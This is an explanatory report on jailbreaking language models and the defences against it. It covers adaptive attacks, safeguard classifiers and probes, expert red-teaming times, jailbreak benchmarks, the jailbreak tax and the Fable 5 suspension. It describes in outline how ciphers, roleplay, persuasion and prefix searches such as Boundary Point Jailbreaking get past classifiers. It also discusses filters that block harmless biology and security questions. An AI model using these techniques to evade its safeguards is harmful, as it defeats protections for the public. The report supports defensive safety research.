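The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a test that used only that attack would have made the model look perfectly safe. On Gemini, a successful search took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting, so the defence added almost no work for the attacker. PIGuard was the most effective defence, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

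People did better than the search on the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because many of them worked on each combination and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

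Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A defence that fails their test may still stop casual attackers, a point they make about filters. Their stronger conclusion is that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence will stop new ones. The rate may not even hold for the same attack under a different system prompt. Park and colleagues tested five changes to the system prompt, and at least one raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack.

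### Is a complete patch impossible?

Repeated failures don't prove that every future defence will fail, but *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues mathematically that training can't fully remove the problem. According to the paper, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, a long enough prompt can bring that behaviour out.

They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

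$$P(s) = \alpha\,P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ very small. But a prompt $s$ changes the balance between the two parts, in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the attacker writes sentences that are typical of $P_-$ and unlikely under $P_+$. If each one multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta}$, then $n$ of them multiply the odds by at least $e^{\beta n}$, and the ill-behaved part eventually dominates however small $\alpha$ was. The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists that brings the model's average behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the ill-behaved part's level, with a length in sentences of

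$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

This is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks. With $\alpha$ at two in a billion and $\beta$ at 10, which fit the paper's rough estimates for Llama models, and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, three sentences are enough. If better training cuts $\alpha$ to four in a billion billion, the attacker needs five.

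Other precautions also lengthen the prompt needed for a jailbreak. A safety-minded system prompt makes the user add text roughly in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user has to outweigh them. Picking the best of several answers adds only the logarithm of their number, divided by $\beta$.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the normal chat model, which turned disagreeable after about three of them. A system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out once an attacker finds the right text.

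Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem also makes two strong assumptions: that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every prompt, and that hostile sentences keep distinguishing it from the well-behaved part. Safety training could undermine the second assumption. If a well-behaved model often receives hostile messages from users and refuses them, such messages are weak evidence that the model is ill-behaved. Anil and colleagues' many-shot results support the general picture, since longer prompts made harmful answers more probable and safety training only moved the starting point. But each added example helped the attack less than the one before, whereas in the simplest version of the theorem every sentence helps equally.

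The theorem also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. It guarantees that a short prompt exists, but that prompt can be very hard to find. The proof constructs one by sampling from $P_-$, which a real attacker can't access. The fine-tuned copy worked as a substitute, but making it required the weights of Llama 2. The theorem covers only the behaviour of the next sentence, and a rude remark is much easier to get than a long, accurate answer to a technical question. It also applies only to a model that doesn't change while the attacker works on it.

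### Patching faster

Peng and colleagues drop that last condition. They accept that attackers will find new jailbreaks, and try to block each kind soon after it appears.

The method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model describes the strategy behind it and writes up to 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. The developer then trains a safeguard classifier on these prompts and on harmless messages, so the patch changes the filter and not the main model.

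The tests covered six kinds of attack, including PAIR, Crescendo, many-shot prompts and ciphers, on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. After the classifier had trained on one example of each kind, the average success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants missing from the training data, such as Morse code when the examples had used other codes, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The system refused only a slightly larger share of harmless messages than before.

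Across both sets of attacks, the success rate fell from 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples to about 1.3% when it also trained on the full set of generated prompts. Another version of the defence used text-matching rules written by a language model. It worked well on the known attacks but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the classifier did, as expected of a patch that depends on exact wording.

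So a patch can cover more than the prompt that led to it. But the researchers chose the variants themselves, and their attackers did not adapt to the new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the system worked might design attacks around it. Meeting the standard of Nasr and colleagues would still require a test against such attacks.

The method also can't start until somebody notices a jailbreak. In the experiments, an automated judge identified the successful attacks after the fact. In deployment, a company has to find them among millions of conversations or hear about them from users, so an attacker who keeps quiet may be able to use a jailbreak for a long time before the company notices. How much this delay matters depends on the harm. A patch after two days can still interrupt a project that needs weeks of help from the model, but it comes too late if a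 single answer is enough to do serious damage.

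## Do filters around the model hold better than refusals?

Peng and colleagues' fast patches changed a safeguard classifier without changing the chat model. This separation is much of a filter's appeal, because training the main model to refuse more can worsen its behaviour on other requests, as the past-tense patch did with GPT-3.5.

A filter can also check the answer. As with circuit breakers, the target is then the recipe itself, however the user asked for it.

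### A written list and two classifiers

Anthropic published one of the best-documented designs, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For the cooking assistant, the list might forbid soup recipes and advice on thickening broth, and allow bread recipes and the history of soup. Without the examples of allowed content, the classifier would tend to block everything about soup.

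A language model with no refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tunes two language models on the mixture to act as classifiers. If the rules change, it edits the list and generates new data.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If $z_k$ is its raw score after token $k$ and $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, the estimate that matters at token $t$ is

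$$\hat p_t = \max_{k \le t}\ \sigma(z_k)$$

The system stops the answer once a token's score passes a threshold. The formula uses the maximum score so far because harmless text later in the answer can't undo a block. Training on the maximum from the start could be unstable, so Anthropic began by training on each token's own score and gradually shifted to the maximum.

### What the first tests found

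Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype filter around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reward for a universal jailbreak was up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. In many of the best reports, participants had exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filter. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that happened to cover enough of the grader's checklist.

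The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too high for a commercial product. A filter that refuses so often will block many jailbreaks even if it is bad at telling them apart from ordinary requests.

Anthropic therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content, aimed only at chemical weapons. This version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance, though refusals rose more for chemistry questions. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

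Anthropic also compared filters with refusals more directly by running a sample of the prompts people wrote during the two-month test against the same model with different layers of protection.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The attacks had a low success rate even against the unprotected model, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the question. Safety training blocked about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model, and the classifiers blocked nearly all the rest. These classifiers were overcautious prototypes. Improved versions did even better while refusing about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, but nobody had yet attacked them specifically.

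In February 2025 Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants later did. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. Their methods included ciphers and roleplay, both familiar since 2023.

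The rules favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could retrain them in normal use.

### The cheaper successor

The first system had a structural weakness because its output classifier never received the question. An answer such as "Simmer it for an hour" can look harmless if the classifier has no information about what "it" is. In Anthropic's next design, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), a single "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This cut the rate of serious breaches by more than half but cost 50% more to run.

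To save money, Anthropic split the screening into two stages. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage doesn't refuse anything, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's own activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

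Training such a probe is awkward, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and the probe has to give a score at every token. "Chop two onions" may begin a soup or a stew. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat onions as moderately suspicious. Anthropic first averages the raw scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and then weights the error at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

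where $\tau$ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. In a soup recipe, the probe can keep its score low during the onions as long as the score rises later. In a stew recipe, any confident alarm carries a large penalty.

When the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

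The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers overlap more in theirs.

Anthropic's testers attacked four versions, again with eight forbidden questions. A serious breach here means a single attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the usual detail.

| Version | Cost of the filter | Serious breaches per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
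|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final version costs roughly 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4, which is an impressive saving. The other improvements are less certain. The company reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first-generation system in this comparison refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer versions refused less than the final one.

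The breach rates are based on few breaches. Testers found 13 serious breaches of the first-generation system in 695,000 attempts, and one of the final system in 198,000. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer versions together had eight breaches in nearly a million attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence for the new design as a whole than for the final version, although the questions and prizes also changed between tests.

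Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Paid testers found none for the two-stage version either, but outside experts with automated tools found some after substantial effort. A bounty programme in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that better-equipped attackers would fail.

### Dual use and the safety margin

Filters work best on topics that few people have a good reason to ask about. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because much of it is dual use, meaning the same skills serve attackers and defenders. In July 2026 Anthropic described how its filters for Claude Fable 5 divide cybersecurity requests into four categories.

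| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

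Penetration testers break into a client's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. A filter can't tell from the text whether a user has the client's permission, and neither could the models in the Talos logs. Anthropic avoids the problem by blocking the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust, so honest professionals can't use the model for this work either.

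The safety margin comes from setting the classifier's threshold low, which also blocks many probably harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful requests score at least 0.7 and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.4 or higher. If a trick lowers every score by 0.2, harmful requests still score at least 0.5 and are blocked. But a borderline request that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.3 and gets through, so whoever finds the trick can truthfully report having got past the filter.

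Anthropic considered the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 to be of this minor kind, including the one that led to the model's suspension that month. It still retrained the classifier, which then blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Small error rates still affect many people. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of 10 million harmless requests, that makes

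$$0.005 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

wrong blocks. Suppose there are also 1,000 harmful requests and the filter catches 95% of them. It then makes 950 correct blocks, and more than 98% of all its blocks are mistakes. At an error rate of 0.05% there would still be 5,000 wrong blocks, about five for each correct one.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones, so that people in other fields could use it while work on the filter continued. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology questions by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so it was still not usable for professional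 biology research.

### How long experts need

The most useful independent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose experts attack the safeguards of leading companies. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, but the time it took had changed.

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
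|---|---|---|
| A leading system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber misuse | Hours, in some cases |

The first two rows are the usual evidence that safeguards have improved. The difference is about fortyfold, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. But this compares only two systems, and both tests concerned biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies, who works at AISI, reported around the same time that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

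AISI attributes the progress to companies' work on defences, including filters, rather than to more capable models. In a public attack competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

The 2026 results are less encouraging. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks that required the model to act over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to Penligent, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI patched those specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

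Dual use makes cybersecurity harder to filter than biology, so these times don't show that filters got worse after 2025. They do show that the large automated search OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 was not enough.

Anthropic's filters have the same problem. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack known since early 2026 evades the company's deployed classifiers 92 to 100% of the time.

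### What the extra hours are worth

On this evidence, a model with filters is harder to break than one that relies on refusals. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that safety training had let through, and the time an expert needed to break the model's biology safeguards rose from ten minutes to most of a working day. The extra effort will deter many people who would have pasted in a prompt from a forum.

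The hours it takes to find a jailbreak offer less protection against a determined attacker, who has to spend them only once. In AISI's ten-minute result, the expert succeeded so fast by applying a weakness that was already public. If someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next user may need only minutes, until the developer notices and retrains the filter.

Refusals have also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which received new training for robustness, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the improvement holds against new attacks, fewer harmful answers will reach the filter, giving it fewer chances to miss one, so it is worth improving both refusals and filters.

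When a model has several layers of safeguards, people can disagree about whether it has been jailbroken. After Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what appeared to be useful answers about explosives and other sensitive subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards. A user can get past the model's refusals without defeating a classifier, either because no classifier covers the subject or because the answer contains too little for one to block.

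None of this protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone who runs such a model themselves can leave out the separate classifier or switch off the probe, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Davies puts open-weight models at about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. For these models, researchers are trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open models of proteins, but that later fine-tuning could undo it.

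## How easily are today's models jailbroken, and how much does it matter?

Published jailbreak success rates against recent leading models range from almost zero to 99%. The range is this wide partly because models and attacks differ a lot, and partly because researchers count successes differently.

### What goes into a success rate

The judge matters most. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues found that common scoring methods rated jailbreaks as considerably more effective than people did, because they gave credit for useless answers. Their own judge is a language model. It decides whether an answer is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

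$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}-2}{8}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cooking assistant agrees to give a minestrone recipe, then writes only that one heats vegetables in water. It hasn't refused, but with 1 for specificity and 2 for being convincing, the answer scores just 0.125. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which got past a model's refusals tended to make the model less capable, so many apparent successes were worth little to an attacker.

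Even good judges disagree about whether a jailbreak produced a harmful answer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had leading models from five companies judge the same 6,840 apparent jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges rated the answer harmful. Only 15.5% of the successes that the PAIR attack program reported against Claude Opus 4.8 met this standard.

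The choice of requests can change the result about as much. In the same study, a persuasion attack worked on 7.6% of all requests to Claude Fable 5.1 but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. The same model would look much weaker on a test set with more requests of that kind.

Some tests report the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, although an attacker can usually make many. By that measure, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports low success rates for jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons from two models of November 2026: 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

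The role a model is told to play also affects how easily it can be jailbroken. Besides the personality prompts described earlier, Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts of the kind that users share online. Depending on the role, the success rate of an attack that normally worked 14% of the time fell by as much as 10 percentage points or rose by as much as 50.

Testers also have to decide whether to include filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests closed models through their developers' services and open models without any safeguard classifier, since an attacker could leave it out. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

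### What it costs to break four leading models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models' safeguards. In July 2026 they attacked four models with requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

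The researchers built the jailbreaks from 67 known techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in an invented technical manual. Another 21 strengthen the attack, such as with a persona or a false claim of authority. The rest disguise the text or add a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones.

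| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the expert-guided combinations were universal. Both the experts and the random search did well and badly in nearly the same domains, so the experts mostly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that the random search had already exposed.

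The zeros are harder to interpret. If one in every 1,000 combinations were a universal jailbreak, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 37% of the time, even though about 100,000 combinations would work. The researchers also excluded methods that adapt to the target's answers, such as PAIR or Boundary Point Jailbreaking. AISI did find universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 (see the last section). Timm and colleagues therefore present their test as a minimum standard that can identify easily broken models but can't establish that a model is secure.

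Safeguards in one domain don't necessarily protect another. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model", since an attacker refused by one model can try another. This is true when the weaker model can do the task, but if only the most capable model can, the attacker still has to get past that model's safeguards.

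Timm and colleagues recommend defences that other developers already use, such as screening a model's input, reasoning and output. For attacks this simple, the gap between companies seems to come more from how much each has invested in safeguards than from an unsolved scientific problem.

### Open models and known attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight models with public weights. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how it sent each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known single-message jailbreaks. The requests covered 11 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation, and the results include 11 attacks. The main measure is the resilience gap, the difference between the share of safe answers without and with the attacks:

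$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{plain}} - S_{\text{attack}}$$

Jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Roleplay prompts and requests wrapped in a data format worked best.

The average gap differed by model size. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which had up to 31 billion parameters. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests.

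That might be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues list other possible explanations. A model may have failed to understand the disguised request, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Judging errors could also contribute, because the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

The benchmark also averages over all 11 attacks, but a real attacker would drop the ones that fail. A model with an average gap near zero could still be easy to break with a single attack.

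### A newer model is not always harder to jailbreak

Franco's study found fixed ciphers and roleplay templates almost useless against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and later added Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. An open model that doesn't refuse requests wrote the prompts for the other attacks, so no human expert was involved.

The persuasion attack rewrites each request once, using tactics such as an appeal to authority, whereas PAIR and TAP adapt their prompts to the target model's answers.

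| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| TAP and persuasion together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Adaptive attacks worked much better than fixed disguises and usually succeeded within one or two revisions. The newest model was the least robust of the three in the combined tests.

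Fable 5 seems to have been safer than Opus 4.8 under TAP mainly because it answered less often, which may also have made it less useful to people with legitimate questions. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the TAP prompts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the prompts that got a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often on both models, at 10.1% and 9.7%. Under persuasion, however, the difference between the models remained among the prompts that got a reply.

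The comparison with Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Franco used a newer attacking model for it, which may account for part of the increase. But a better attacker should have helped TAP as well, and among answered prompts TAP's success rate rose only from 9.7% on Fable 5 to 12.1% on Fable 5.1, while persuasion's rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. The new attacker probably doesn't explain all of persuasion's increase, although the scorer guiding TAP had also changed.

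The models also had different weak points. Opus 4.8 was more likely to help with ransomware and election interference, Fable 5.1 with manipulation and white-collar crime, and Fable 5 with misinformation. A company choosing the safest model would therefore need to know what its users are likely to ask.

Franco's attacks drew 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Franco let the attacks adapt and counted every harmful answer, on subjects ranging from hate speech to copyright. FAR.AI used fixed prompts and counted only methods that worked reliably in areas where Anthropic has its strongest filters. It is hard to get dependable help with weapons work from the model, but a program can still get harmful answers from it on many other subjects.

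### The jailbreak tax

Getting an answer is only useful if the answer is good. Many jailbreaks make a model do extra work, such as decoding a cipher or keeping up a role, and it may then do worse on the actual task. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{plain}}}$$

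If a model answers 80% of exam questions correctly when asked plainly and 60% inside a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, as a stand-in for dangerous tasks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

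When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that misreads a question usually answers it incorrectly. Roleplay and injected instructions reduced the stronger models' performance very little. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbroken answers were often poor, which is consistent with these results because the models available then had less spare capacity.

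The tax would still help defenders if attackers had to accept it to get past the filters. To test whether they do, Zhu and colleagues used each jailbreak to send 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models, then checked the exchanges with Anthropic's latest deployed classifier.

| Jailbreak | Share of requests that passed the filter | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
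| An injected instruction aimed at the classifier | Up to 84% | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers, such as one based on Fibonacci numbers | 52–92% | About a third |

Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever passed. Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses an automated search to find a prefix to the request that misleads the classifier. The request stays readable, and the main model can apparently ignore the prefix. Versions that fooled the classifier more completely did not make the answers worse.

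Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on harder work. The average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that needed the least. In an early test on a task with many steps, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Building a weapon is more like that task than like a multiple-choice exam, so the 7.7% figure may understate the loss a real attacker would face.

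Even so, the jailbreak tax falls as models improve. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on it when arguing that a model is safe to release. The finding is more credible because Anthropic has no obvious interest in exaggerating how well its own models work after a jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak that leaves a model's abilities intact may still give an attacker little advantage if the same help is available elsewhere. In June 2026 this became the main point in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

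Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. In one case, the Amazon researchers whose report set off the dispute had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

The government learned of their report and, on June 12, issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*,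 by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons is secondhand. The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Axios, in a passage quoted by Willison, wrote that "one option" was to make sure Anthropic's models can't be jailbroken, though it said this might be impossible. Axios did not describe this option as a formal government demand.

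The case for caution was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A serious bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could have given anyone access to the same abilities, and nobody could know at first how serious this one was.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and minor. According to its later tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. It also said that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, and that recalling products over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases.

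If those tests are right, the examples in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what the report contained, so they could not show what someone might have found by using the same technique on other software.

The company nevertheless retrained its classifier to block the technique. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. It accepted a fix for one technique, without any promise that Fable 5 couldn't be jailbroken.

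### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious the bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

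The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs once they have the technique.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

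Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak with the same output would get CJS-0 today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

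This is a sensible way to judge a single report, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's choice of baseline. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, which would put it at or near CJS-0. An official who expected the technique to work on harder targets could score it much higher.

The baseline can include other AI models, which creates another problem. If someone can jailbreak a competitor's model for $58, the same help from Fable 5 may count as no gain. Every developer could then call its own jailbreaks minor because the others' models are just as easy to break.

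The draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the proposal one of the most important parts of Anthropic's announcement. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four scores.

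*Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scheme by the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, treats a technique that works on ten models as far more dangerous than one that works on a single model. Anthropic's four scores don't include a separate one for the number of models affected.

### Who grades the reports?

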